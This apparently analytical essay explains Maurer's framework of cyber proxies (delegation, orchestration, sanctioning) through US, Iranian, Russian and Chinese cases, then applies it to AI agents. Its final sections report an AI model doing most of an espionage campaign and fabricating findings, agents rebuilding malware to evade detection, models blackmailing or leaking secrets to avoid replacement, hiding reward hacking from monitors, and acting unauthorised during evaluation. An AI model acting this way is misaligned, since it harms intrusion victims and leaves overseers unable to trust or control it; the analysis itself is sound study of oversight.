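# Tim Maurer's Theory of Cyber Proxies and Its Use as an Analogy for AI Agents

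## What Maurer's 2018 book says about states and the hackers who act for them

Tim Maurer's *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) examines how governments get hackers outside the state to act for them, and how much control the governments keep. Maurer was then co-director of the Cyber Policy Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He calls these hackers "cyber proxies" and studies them in the United States, Iran, Syria, China and the former Soviet Union, especially Russia. The word "mercenaries" in the title was the publisher's idea. In his doctoral dissertation, *Cyberspace and International Relations* (2019), Maurer wrote that he had proposed "Cyber Proxies" instead, because the book rejects older words such as "mercenary" and "privateer".

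Around 2013, Maurer noticed that scholars debating whether cyber war would ever take place focused almost entirely on states, while professional intrusion investigators told him about criminals, companies selling their services, and "hacktivists", who hack for political causes. His work grew out of this mismatch. He asked why states and hackers form relationships, how governments deal with people outside the state, and who is responsible for what those people do.

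In one of Maurer's opening examples, hackers with alleged ties to North Korea tried to steal nearly $1 billion from the central bank of Bangladesh in February 2016. He put the sum at 0.58 percent of the country's GDP. *Projecting Power*, Mannan's 2019 review of the book, adds that the hackers watched the bank's network for months, collected passwords and worked their way into SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment orders. Five of their orders, worth $81 million in total, went through. A later US criminal complaint against one of the alleged hackers, Park Jin Hyok, described his employer, Chosun Expo, as a front for the North Korean government. The company had begun as a joint venture with South Korea to run a shopping and lottery website. It still sold ordinary programming work to customers, while a manager and a separate political attaché watched the staff. So the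 hackers worked at some distance from the government, which could still supervise them closely.

### What counts as a cyber proxy

Maurer defines a cyber proxy as an intermediary that carries out or directly contributes to an offensive cyber action that a beneficiary knowingly enables, either actively or through inaction. The beneficiary need not be a state. For example, Maurer mentions film companies in India that hired a firm to take piracy websites offline. His book, though, is about states as beneficiaries and non-state hackers as proxies.

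Maurer calls a hacker's action "offensive" if it involves getting into a system without the owner's consent. As the one exception, he also counts denial-of-service attacks, which don't require entry but flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The definition therefore excludes paid commenters who spread propaganda on social media. Maurer left the amount of damage out of the definition because a hacker's aims and abilities can change quickly. He cites Iranian hackers who boasted of defacing websites and three years later were trying to reach the control system of a dam.

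Maurer's definition is unusual because it counts hackers as a government's proxies even if the government does nothing, provided it knows what they are doing. Mannan contrasts this with a dictionary definition of a proxy, "a person authorized to act for another". A government that watches hackers attack a neighbour from its own territory and leaves them alone has no proxy by that standard, since it authorised nobody. Maurer chose the broader definition because much of the activity he wanted to explain takes place with a government's knowledge but without its orders, and a narrower definition would have excluded it.

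Mannan thinks this definition of "proxy" is too broad. It groups Raytheon, a defence contractor that helps the US government carry out its own operations, with the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of young supporters of President Assad who did the hacking themselves. He also doubts that WikiLeaks is a proxy, though the definition would probably include it. This is a good objection to anyone who treats "proxy" as a finding of guilt. It is a weaker objection to Maurer, who uses the word to define a field of study and makes the important distinctions within it using a scale of control.

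Maurer had worked on that scale before the book. In 2013 and 2015, groups of experts from UN member states agreed that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts, but neither group defined a proxy. To fill that gap, Maurer (2016) compared existing definitions in *‘Proxies’ and Cyberspace* and sorted relationships by how detached the hackers are from the state.

### Why states use outsiders

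States have hired outside fighters since antiquity, and Maurer sees the use of cyber proxies as much the same practice, except that a hacker can do harm on the other side of the world without going there, and for very little money. Hackers also had the necessary skills early on. Maurer cites the historian Jason Healey, who dates the start of cyber conflict to 1986, when German hackers searched thousands of US computer files and sold what they stole to the KGB.

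Mannan draws four reasons for using proxies from the book:

- Talent is scarce. Many non-state groups have been hacking for longer than governments have, and governments struggle to recruit people for their own cyber units.
- A state can deny involvement, because tracing an attack to a computer or even to a group does not by itself establish that a government was behind it.
- Proxies cost less and carry less risk. No soldiers die, and elected governments avoid the anger of voters over casualties.
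- A relationship with capable hackers may keep them from turning on the state or getting in its way.

The last of these is less obvious than the others. Maurer gives the example of hacktivists who shut down a web forum that a government was quietly monitoring for intelligence. He also describes Chinese "patriotic hackers" who offered to help their government with its security, were turned away, and began defacing its websites.

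Outsiders' greater skill does not explain every state's use of proxies. Economists and political scientists usually explain delegation by specialisation, meaning that a government hands work to people who do it better. Canfil, in *Honing Cyber Attribution* (2016), pointed out that if military and intelligence services are the better hackers, some other motive must explain why states delegate attacks. Maurer would partly agree, since he names the United States as an exception to the rule that outsiders had the skills first. Deniability or cost must therefore explain more of a strong cyber power's decision to delegate, while a weaker state may have no hackers of its own.

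Maurer lists four conditions for a proxy relationship to form: suitable people must exist outside the state, the state must see a need for them, it must be able to mobilise them, and they must benefit. Ukraine's government after 2014 had plenty of volunteers but, according to people Maurer interviewed, could not absorb them.

### The principal-agent problem

Once a state has found its hackers, it faces what economists and political scientists call a principal-agent problem. The principal hands over a task and the agent does it, as with an employer and an employee or a client and a lawyer. Trouble arises because the two want different things and the agent knows more than the principal does. The principal cannot be sure how skilled or loyal the agent is before the work starts, and cannot see everything the agent does once it is under way. The missing information would matter little if the two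 had the same aims, and a principal that could see everything could simply correct the agent.

"Agency slack" is the gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does. In explaining Maurer's use of the theory, Mannan takes the term from Idean Salehyan's 2010 article on states that delegate war to rebel organisations. He also cites a 2010 article by Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps on state-sponsored terrorism, which showed that agents can have goals and priorities of their own. The same problem arises in hacking. A hacker working for a government may also steal for himself, or take risks that the government would never have approved. In the worst case, the agent turns the strength it got from its principal against that principal, which writers call the "Frankenstein problem".

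Maurer takes four remedies from this literature. A principal can screen candidates, monitor the work, and punish disobedience, for instance with fines, exclusion from future contracts or arrest. It can also use several agents at once, so that competition keeps each of them weak.

A standard textbook model, which is not Maurer's, shows how these remedies fit together. Suppose that a proxy gains *g* by disobeying, that the principal catches it with probability *p*, and that a proxy loses *F* when the principal catches it. If the proxy keeps *g* either way, disobedience is worth *g* − *pF* to it on average. A proxy that cares only about this sum disobeys when

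*g* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose a contract hacker could sell stolen data on the side for $50,000 (*g*) but would lose $400,000 in fines and future fees if caught (*F*). If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the expected loss is $40,000, so the hacker comes out $10,000 ahead on average by cheating. At 12.5 percent the hacker breaks even. At 15 percent the expected loss is $60,000, so the hacker obeys. The principal could get the same result by keeping the chance of discovery at 10 percent and raising the penalty to $600,000. Screening lowers *g* by selecting people who have little to gain from betrayal. Competition raises *F* because a principal with a replacement at hand can more easily dismiss someone.

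By the same arithmetic, deniability makes hackers harder to deter. A state that wants to be able to disown its hackers keeps its distance from them, which makes them harder to monitor. If the chance of discovery falls to 2 percent, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to deter the same hacker, and few hackers have that much to lose. Hackers can also move beyond the state's reach. In the interview *Don’t Believe What Putin Is Saying About ‘Patriotic’ Russian Hackers*, Maurer and Farrell (2017) discussed reports that some Russian hackers were leaving for Southeast Asia to worry less about a visit from the security service. In the model, such a move lowers both *p* and *F*.

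In the model, the agent is motivated by money. A hacker who believes in the state's cause may not want to cheat, or may want to go much further than the state does, and fines are poorly suited to either case.

### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

In his dissertation, Maurer described the book as drawing on principal-agent theory "and its critique", and for the critique he cited a 2015 volume on orchestration edited by Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl. He combined both with studies of how states tolerate terrorists to define three kinds of relationship between states and hackers. Each covers part of a single spectrum of control, and his chapter titles describe them as a tight leash, a loose leash and no leash at all.

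**Delegation** is the closest relationship. The state gives a proxy authority, pay and a defined task, and keeps effective control over how the proxy does it. A contract backed by the four remedies holds the proxy to the task. Maurer's model case is the private contractor working for the US military. Principal-agent theory describes this relationship best, because there is an actual task and a principal who can check on it.

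In **orchestration**, the state supports hackers who already share its goals, without directing each thing they do. Maurer lists funding, tools and information as forms of support, and names Iran as a good example. The idea comes from *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2015), by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, which contrasts the "hard" control of a contract with the "soft" control of like-minded intermediaries who take part voluntarily. The paper is about governing through third parties, such as regulatory agencies and independent central banks, and Maurer applied its distinction to cyberattacks. Shared conviction largely replaces the monitoring used in delegation and costs the state less, but it works only as far as the two sides agree. When they disagree, the state can withdraw its money or tools, but it has no contract to enforce.

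**Sanctioning** is the loosest relationship. Maurer uses the word to mean approval through inaction, not penalties. The state knows about the hackers and gives them no active help, but it chooses not to stop them, which leaves them free from arrest. He took the idea from writers on counterterrorism, who speak of "passive support". Since the state has assigned no task, it has nothing to hold the hackers to except, in some countries, an understanding that they leave domestic targets alone. Principal-agent theory is least useful here because agency slack requires an assigned task, although the state can still come to regret what it tolerated.

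Sometimes a government tolerates hackers because they are popular and a crackdown would cause a backlash. Sometimes it fears that a crackdown would fail and expose its weakness, which Maurer describes as a gap between the power a state projects and the power it has. Foreign governments also object less to tolerance than to active support. Tolerated hackers are also a reserve, and Maurer told Farrell that Russia's permissiveness lets its government mobilise them when it needs them.

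In *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, a largely admiring review, Weber (2018) questioned the line between delegation and orchestration. Maurer presents delegation as a businesslike choice and treats shared ideology as a feature of orchestration. Weber replied that ideology matters in American contracting too. Contractors on US cyber operations must be citizens with security clearances, and American security firms hesitate to publish reports on American or European hacking groups, even though nobody has hired them to stay silent. Weber is right that loyalty helps tie both kinds of proxy to the state. But Maurer ranks relationships by how much control the state has, so a patriotic contractor whom the government supervises every day is still at the delegation end. He avoided classifying proxies by motive because motives are mixed and change over time.

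Outsiders struggle to establish how much control a state has over its proxies, because governments hide the payments and instructions that would show it. Maurer concedes that data on proxies is "very limited". He studied a small number of cases, and his sources included court documents and interviews. States can also combine the three relationships or switch between them, although he found that each state tends to favour one.

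Maurer advises governments to supervise hackers in their own countries more closely, with reporting requirements and regular discussion of whether the two sides still want the same things. According to Weber, Maurer argues that this serves a state's own interest because it keeps escalation under the state's control and limits the spread of hacking capabilities. But a government that supervises its hackers closely will find it harder to disown them, and deniability is one of the main reasons for using a proxy. Maurer does not expect that other governments can be persuaded to give up proxies, and Mannan quotes him as hoping only "to nudge rather than to dictate".

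## The book's country cases and how they look after 2018

### The United States

The United States comes closest to the tight supervision that Maurer recommends. In *Cyber Mercenaries and the Crisis in Ukraine*, an excerpt from the book, he notes that US Cyber Command, the military's command for hacking and network defence, awarded six private companies a $460 million contract in May 2016. The work included help with offensive operations.

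Mannan takes the rules for such contractors from the book. A firm must be American-owned or obtain a government clearance called a National Interest Determination. Its employees on the project must be US citizens with top secret clearance. They may not work remotely, and some sit in the same building as the officials they work for. Those who pass work to other countries, or who steal or disclose secrets, risk civil penalties and arrest.

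In the textbook model, contractors who misbehave are more likely to be caught because they work on site. The clearance also gives them more to lose, because without it they can no longer do this kind of work for anyone in the US government. La Rue (2022), in *Outsourcing the Cyber Kill Chain*, also argued that contracting minimises command-and-control risk, but warned that it could normalise the use of proxies and expand the market for highly skilled operators. Mannan mentions DarkMatter, a company that the United Arab Emirates set up and staffed with former NSA and CIA employees, and which targeted foreign ministries. Those people had worked for the US government directly, but contractors can take their skills elsewhere just as easily, and the US government has much less hold over someone who works for another state.

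After discussing the loyalty of American contractors, Weber extends the point to FireEye, an American security company that voluntarily published reports on a Chinese and a Russian hacking group. He suggests that this could count as orchestration under Maurer's framework. But FireEye doesn't fit Maurer's definition of a cyber proxy here, because it published research and did not break into any systems.

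Maurer also wrote that, based on the available data, liberal democracies "seem more likely" to control their proxies tightly. The United States is the only long-established liberal democracy among his main cases, so the pattern is tentative at best.

### Iran and Syria

Iran's government recruited people who were already hacking for political reasons. Mannan explains that it had built up its capabilities quickly after protests spread over the internet and after attacks on its nuclear facilities, allegedly by the United States and Israel. According to Weber, from 2012 it coordinated and paid students who had previously acted on their own. Much of the detail comes from an indictment of seven Iranian hackers that the US government unsealed in March 2016. Some of the hackers also trained members of Iran's intelligence services. A government that learns hacking from its proxies will struggle to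 check their work, so it must rely more on their sharing its goals.

Weber argues that Maurer puts too much weight on domestic politics and too little on international events, citing Iran's switch to espionage after the 2015 nuclear deal. If the same hackers made the switch, it would also mean that loose state control was enough to change what they did. The indictment is less help on this point because prosecutors can document payments and contacts but seldom learn what happens when a state and its hackers disagree, which is where orchestration should differ most from delegation.

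Syria's case is less clear. The Syrian Electronic Army described itself as "a group of enthusiastic Syrian youths" and began with minor denial-of-service attacks. Maurer classes its relationship with the government as orchestration. But Weber places the group inside the Syrian Computer Society, which President Assad controlled, and says it supplied military intelligence and targeted the opposition. By Weber's account, the group was closer to an arm of the state than its self-description suggests.

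### Russia and the former Soviet Union

In the former Soviet Union, sanctioning arose from a surplus of skilled people. Maurer (2018), in *Why the Russian Government Turns a Blind Eye to Cybercriminals*, described strong technical universities, a Russian software industry that lost about half its companies after the 1998 economic crash, and government security jobs in Ukraine that paid around $3,000 a year. Crime paid far better and carried little risk as long as the victims lived abroad.

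Russia enforced that condition. Maurer cites malware designed to spare local residents' computers, and a website that paid people to install spyware in dozens of countries but refused Russian traffic. In 2012 Russian police arrested eight men who had stolen about $4 million from several dozen banks, including Russian ones, and released a video of one of them weeping after the raid. So the Russian state could stop hackers when it wanted to. In Ukraine, tolerance of hackers sometimes had more to do with corruption. A man whom US investigators accused of credit-card fraud left prison after two influential politicians persuaded a judge to drop the case, and he later won a seat in parliament.

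The hack of Yahoo, which began in 2014, went well beyond tolerance. According to a US indictment, two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, "protected, directed, facilitated and paid" two criminal hackers:

- Karim Baratov lived in Canada and broke into individual email accounts for about $100 each. He showed proof of access, received his money and then handed over the password.
- Alexsey Belan was on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals and had escaped to Russia. He got into Yahoo's network, and in return the officers shielded him from arrest and told him how investigators identify hackers. They also let him steal gift card and credit card numbers and use the contacts from more than 30 million accounts for a spam campaign.

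The officers did not need to watch Baratov, because he earned nothing unless he delivered. Belan stood to lose his refuge, which was worth much more than a fee, and his thefts were in effect part of his pay. Both men had a defined task, so the arrangement was closer to delegation than to sanctioning. Maurer describes how sanctioning can lead to delegation. He quotes Oleg Gordievsky, a former KGB officer, on a man caught committing a cybercrime who had to choose between prison and working for the FSB. A state that tolerates crime selectively can use the threat of arrest to recruit criminals.

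Maurer's three examples of politically motivated attacks are also hard to classify. In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital, against Russian warnings, and denial-of-service attacks then cut Estonians off from news sites, bank accounts and government websites. Mannan reports that Maurer treats this as sanctioning, meaning that Russia tolerated the actions of a pro-Russian youth movement. But Maurer also notes that a member of Russia's parliament openly acknowledged that the movement, Nashi, was mobilised to support the attack, which would go beyond tolerance if officials did the mobilising.

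Hackers used the same kind of attack during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. Maurer acknowledges disagreement over whether this was orchestration or sanctioning. He coined the term "blitz orchestration" for the sudden mobilisation of hackers in support of a state. Weber also applies the term to Estonia and Ukraine.

Both sides in Ukraine had volunteers from 2014. Maurer met Eugene Dokukin in Kyiv in July 2015. Dokukin had recruited unpaid volunteers over social media and called himself commander of the Ukrainian Cyber Forces. The group varied from a few dozen to a few hundred people, most with no technical background. They watched security camera feeds without permission, flooded websites with traffic, leaked documents from Russia's interior ministry and reported separatists' accounts to PayPal. Some lived in Germany and Britain, out of reach of Ukrainian police, so even a determined government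 would have struggled to control them.

On the other side, Maurer again saw sanctioning by Russia, but later evidence suggests closer ties. The analysis site Re: Russia (2025) links CyberBerkut, a group that attacked Ukrainian government sites and media during the annexation of Crimea, to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Mannan had already suspected in 2019 that Russia orchestrates its hackers as much as it tolerates them, because it wants to be a great power again and so has an active interest in what they do. That argument is weak, since a state's ambitions don't show which hackers it helps or how much, but the GRU link is better evidence for the same conclusion.

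### China

According to Weber's summary of the book, the Chinese government tolerated hackers under Jiang Zemin (1994–2003), moved to orchestration under Hu Jintao (2003–13), and has favoured delegation under Xi Jinping since 2013. It tightened its hold on hackers by setting up militias, which are part-time units at universities and companies, and over the same years it tightened control of China's internet as a whole. Maurer treats delegation as a goal that the government had not yet achieved.

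Later research on the militias supports him. Margin Research's *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (2025) describes a decade of reform that turned them from a marginal resource into a significant part of the Chinese military's cyber forces. Their members are civilian volunteers, and local governments help lead the units. But Green (2025), in *Cyber Militias Redux*, points out that Chinese law makes militias one of the three parts of the armed forces, alongside the regular military and the People's Armed Police. This is a problem for Maurer's framework, which is about hackers outside the state, because a proxy under tight enough government control becomes part of the state.

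Maurer partly explains the differences between countries by what their governments fear. NATO members speak of "cybersecurity" and worry about spying and damage to computer systems. Russia and China prefer "information security" and also worry about content that could unsettle their populations. Weber finds this contrast too simple. The United States also tries to influence what people abroad read and hear, for instance through the broadcaster Voice of America and support for civil society groups. Russia may avoid destructive attacks because it fears retaliation, whatever its view of information. States might therefore want several kinds of proxy, some for propaganda and some for sabotage. This is a fair criticism of Maurer's explanation of what proxies are for, but it matters less for his scale of control, since a government that cares a great deal about content may supervise its hackers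 closely or hardly at all.

### Russia's proxies in the war on Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many more groups have hacked on Russia's behalf or to its benefit. *Holding cyber proxies to account* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, sorts them into six categories. It draws on Maurer's idea of a spectrum but does not use his three labels, so the right-hand column below gives the nearest label for each category.

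| Group | Russian control, according to Chatham House | Nearest of Maurer's relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies that intelligence services commission or guide | High to medium | Delegation or orchestration |
| Tolerated criminals, such as Conti and LockBit | Medium | Sanctioning |
| Mercenaries and contractors | Medium | Delegation |
| Ideological hacktivists, such as KillNet and NoName057(16) | Low to medium | Orchestration or sanctioning |
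| Commercial suppliers, such as web hosts that knowingly serve criminals | Willing collaboration, no direct state relationship | Sanctioning, if the state knows |
| Influence operators, who spread leaks and propaganda | Varies | Any of the three, if they take part in hacking |

Chatham House gives a "medium" rating to both the criminals Russia tolerates and the contractors it pays, though they belong at opposite ends of Maurer's scale. Its reasons are that the criminals sometimes respond to signals from the intelligence services, while the contractors work for profit, without anything like the American rules on clearances and offices. So a contract alone is a poor guide to control. Chatham House's categories also sort groups partly by motive, which Maurer avoided, and some groups fit two categories. For example, From Russia With Love used ransomware, as a criminal gang would, against Ukrainian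 defence and logistics organisations in 2022, but its aim was to disrupt them for political reasons, not to collect ransoms.

The hacktivists are the hardest to classify. KillNet attacked the websites of hospitals and airports in several European countries, and NoName057(16) timed its attacks to announcements of military aid or of economic measures against Russia. That timing could equally reflect orders from officials or volunteers responding to the news. Chatham House concedes that public evidence often reveals "alignment with state objectives rather than direct evidence of state tasking".

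It describes NoName057(16) and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn as primarily self-directed. Yet it cites a December 2025 announcement in which the US Justice Department called both groups "state-sponsored". US prosecutors alleged that the GRU had founded, funded and directed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. In Maurer's terms, "state-sponsored" corresponds to delegation and "state-supported" to orchestration. If the prosecutors are right, a group that looked like patriotic volunteers was under close state control. Criminal groups can be under such control too. Re: Russia reports that Evil Corp, a ransomware group, attacked NATO's systems under the FSB's direction.

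Some analysts would drop the word "proxy". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objects that the word implies a hierarchy led by the state, which does not always exist in Russia. Maurer's definition answers much of this objection because it includes hackers whom the state merely tolerates. But his categories are more reliable for describing a particular operation than a group, let alone a whole country. Chatham House finds that groups rebrand, split and merge, and that some occupy several positions at once.

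### China's contract hackers

i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to the police and intelligence services, became widely known in February 2024, when someone posted a large collection of its internal documents online. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight of its employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police. According to the prosecutors, i-Soon sometimes hacked at the request of that ministry or of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. At other times it hacked on its own initiative and then sold the stolen data, or tried to. It dealt with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

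A firm that hacks at a state's request is working under delegation, one of Maurer's three relationships. None of the three fits well when the firm hacks first and looks for a buyer afterwards, because the state pays for the result but never assigned the task. The state can still influence such a firm through what it buys. Suppose that breaking into an inbox costs i-Soon $2,000 and that a bureau would pay $10,000 for the contents. The firm profits on average if the chance of a sale is above 20 percent, so it will go after whatever it thinks officials want. Officials cannot prevent an embarrassing attack this way, because the attack is over by the time they see the data.

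Having many customers further weakens the state's control over the firm. One of Maurer's remedies is for a state to hire several agents so that they compete, but here many offices of the same state could buy from one firm. The firm might carry out an intrusion that one bureau would not have ordered and still find a buyer at another. Beijing could set the general rules without choosing the targets.

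The claim that China has been tightening control holds better for the militias than for the contractors. Maurer called delegation an aspiration, and the i-Soon case suggests that it was still an aspiration more than a decade into Xi's rule. Chatham House describes China's hackers today as a flourishing web of overlapping actors, which is hard to reconcile with a state that closely directs each of them.

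### Whether proxies still buy deniability

These cases also raise the question of whether a proxy still hides the state behind it. Canfil, who had earlier questioned why capable states delegate attacks at all, argued in *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022) that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile for states. The indictments give this view some support, since US prosecutors named the FSB officers in the Yahoo case and the police officers in the i-Soon case. A government can also retaliate without evidence that would persuade a court.

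On the other hand, Chatham House (2026) concludes that proxies still give Russia's leadership plausible deniability and help protect it from economic penalties. Both views can be right, because deniability is a matter of degree. Foreign intelligence services may be certain who was behind an attack while the public evidence is still open to dispute, which can delay a joint response by allies who must first agree on what happened. A state may also want Belan's skills or KillNet's volunteers even if using them gives it no deniability.

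Around the time the book came out, Maurer predicted that if the United States imposed serious costs on malicious hacking, other countries would control their proxies more tightly. He also predicted that if it raised the costs only a little, hackers would mostly get better at hiding. Russia's record since 2022 fits the second outcome better. If the allegations about Cyber Army of Russia Reborn are true, the GRU tightly controlled the group but publicly presented it as volunteers.

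## Are AI agents like proxies? The question of control

### Who makes the comparison

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Writers on war were comparing machines with proxies before today's AI agents existed. In *Surrogate warfare*, Krieg and Rickli (2019) put arming proxies and flying armed drones in the same category, and devoted a chapter to "externalizing the burden of war to the machine". GCSP, the Geneva security centre where Rickli works, says surrogate warfare differs from proxy warfare because "technology has become a surrogate in its own right". But a drone controlled by a pilot makes few choices of its own, so Krieg and Rickli's category includes machines that pose no principal-agent problem.

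Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, suggested that states or criminals could place independent AI attackers around the world, with little to connect them to whoever built or deployed them. He described these as "scalable alternatives to existing proxies". He added that an attacker could plant instructions in data that other people's AI agents read, turning harmless systems into "unwitting proxies". Lohn calls his assessments preliminary.

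Ahana Datta Fasel's *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation* (RUSI, October 2026) starts with the untrained, easily replaced people whom Russia recruits for sabotage in Europe. She argues that AI agents that try a new approach after each failure could make such pressure cheaper and more persistent, but adds that there is no evidence that Russia is already using them to run a coordinated campaign against NATO. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* applies principal-agent theory to AI agents without drawing on the literature on proxies. No published work seems to have applied Maurer's categories of delegation, orchestration and sanctioning to AI agents.

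Lohn writes of AI agents as alternatives to proxies, but proxies may also use AI agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, expect that contractors, proxies and security firms could be early adopters. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, notes that a US memorandum on private firms' role in cyber operations does not rule out AI agents. If a contractor used them, the state would have to control the contractor, who would have to control the software.

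### A tool or a proxy?

All of Maurer's cases are people or organisations, but the wording of his definition does not exclude software. It also does not require the intermediary to know whom it serves, so even Lohn's hijacked AI agents could fit. But a computer worm, which spreads by itself following a fixed routine, could fit too. If every worm is a proxy, the term no longer distinguishes the intermediaries that a state might struggle to control.

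Unlike a worm, an AI agent has discretion. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) contrasts older hacking tools, whose output is mostly predictable, with AI agents that adapt their tactics and make decisions a human expert used to make.

Rickli and Knappe (2026) argue in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that this discretion has a limit. They call today's systems "human-agency AI" because people still set the broad goals and the systems work out how to reach them. On this view, someone who uses an AI agent extends their own ability to act, much as they would with a tool.

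Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite view in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They argue that principal-agent theory applies wherever the agent has information the principal lacks and the two have conflicting goals, and that AI agents meet both conditions. An AI agent works from material its supervisor hasn't read, and its internal calculations are hard to interpret. As evidence of conflicting goals, they cite simulated workplaces in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

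The evidence for hidden information is much better than the evidence for lasting goals. Staged tests show that a model can act against its principal, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary work. Still, the origin of the broad goal is a poor way to tell a tool from a proxy. i-Soon was a proxy when it broke into an inbox at a ministry's request, even though the goal came from the ministry. It matters more whether the intermediary makes choices that the principal can't see and might not want. AI agents do make such choices, though it is doubtful that they usually do so to serve their own interests.

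### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected hackers using its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a few successful intrusions.

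Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, according to a rough estimate Anthropic made from the pace and pattern of activity. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At its peak, it made several requests a second.

The human operators kept a few decisions for themselves. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and decided what data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operators spent five to twenty minutes. In Maurer's terms this looks like delegation, with a defined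 task and a principal who can stop the work at set points.

But the operators relied on Claude for much of the information they used to decide what to approve. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

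This is agency slack, since the operators wanted accurate reports and did not get them. A contract hacker who makes up a password and claims to have stolen it probably wants to be paid for it. Claude had no fee to collect and no other employer to please, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests it was trying to frustrate the operation. The usual explanation is "hallucination", the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. So a principal can lose control of the work even when the agent has no competing interest.

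Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found AI agents working with even less supervision. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuild it until they no longer did. Scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and copied victims' files without human involvement. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran thirteen AI agents that collected publicly accessible documents on a schedule, also without human involvement. Collecting such documents would not normally count as an offensive action under Maurer's definition. Across the cases, people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

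### Screening and monitoring

A state that hires a hacker can check the person's background, as the US government does with its contractors. The equivalent for an AI agent is testing before use. This is easier in one respect, because a tester can put the same model through the same task a thousand times. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out, however, that an AI agent's behaviour varies with its surroundings and changes as it acquires new tools, so a system that passes a test may behave less safely later or in another setting. They therefore want continuous monitoring and the power to suspend an AI agent, in addition to approval before use.

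A model may also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Rauba and colleagues treat this as adverse selection, the economists' term for a situation in which one party hides what it is like until it has the job, and compare it to a seller concealing a used car's faults. If models do this, more testing of the same kind won't help much, because testers would need situations that the model can't distinguish from real use.

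Monitoring seems to be the remedy that improves most when the proxy is an AI agent. A hacker can act without leaving a record, whereas software can log every command an AI agent issues. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept structured files on the systems it had found and the data it had taken, which let one operator take over from another. But reading all of these records is difficult, and Rauba and colleagues argue that monitoring stops being practical once it takes longer than doing the task would have. They add that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. An operator who reads only a summary is relying on the AI agent's own description of its work.

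The principal also has to receive the logs. Lohn notes that communication between an attacker and software inside a victim's network can alert the defenders, and that an AI agent that makes its own decisions would need to communicate less. But an agent that seldom reports back is harder to supervise, and states face the same trade-off with human hackers.

In August 2026, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. If this can happen while evaluators are watching, a hacking group with less time to supervise its agents should expect it too.

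### Punishment and the arithmetic of cheating

In the textbook model, an agent disobeys when its gain *g* exceeds *p* × *F*, the chance of discovery times the penalty. A 15 percent chance of discovery was enough to deter the contract hacker from disobeying.

Claude's false reports do not fit this model. Claude gained nothing by inventing a password, so *g* was zero, and the model predicts perfect obedience whenever *p* and *F* are positive. *F* is also hard to define, because an AI agent has no savings, licence or liberty to lose. Its operator can shut it down, which stops the work, or its developer can retrain it, which may correct the fault, but both are closer to repairing a machine than to deterring a person.

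The chance of discovery still matters with an AI agent, but it only affects how many honest errors are caught, not how many are made. The hacker behaved well even in the work that nobody checked, because he couldn't know which part that would be. An AI agent will make just as many honest errors however often someone checks and however large the penalty is. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 findings, of which 50 are false. If its operators check 15 percent of the findings at random, they will catch seven or eight of the false ones on average and miss more than 40. To miss no more than five on average, they would have to check 90 percent.

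Rauba and colleagues would object that developers train models to maximise an objective, so incentives should matter more for AI agents than for people, who are often irrational. This has some force where a model has learned to pursue a high score, because *g* is then whatever the training rewarded, and a developer can change it. But they themselves doubt that reward signals are enough, because these signals have not prevented models from acting to preserve themselves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues made the training reward penalise detection by a monitor. Under strong optimisation, models kept cheating but hid their intention in their written reasoning, so the penalty lowered *p*.

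A threat of shutdown could even be harmful. In the simulated workplaces, the prospect of replacement was one of the things that led models to misbehave. If a model acts to avoid shutdown, a larger *F* also means a larger *g*, because escaping the penalty is part of the gain. Those scenarios were artificial, but they are a reason not to assume that harsher penalties make AI agents more obedient.

### Competition and AI agents that check one another

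Maurer's fourth remedy is to use several agents, so that each knows the principal can replace it. The threat of replacement does not deter an AI agent with nothing to lose, and copies of one model may share the same faults. Only cross-checking, in which some AI agents review the work of others, still applies.

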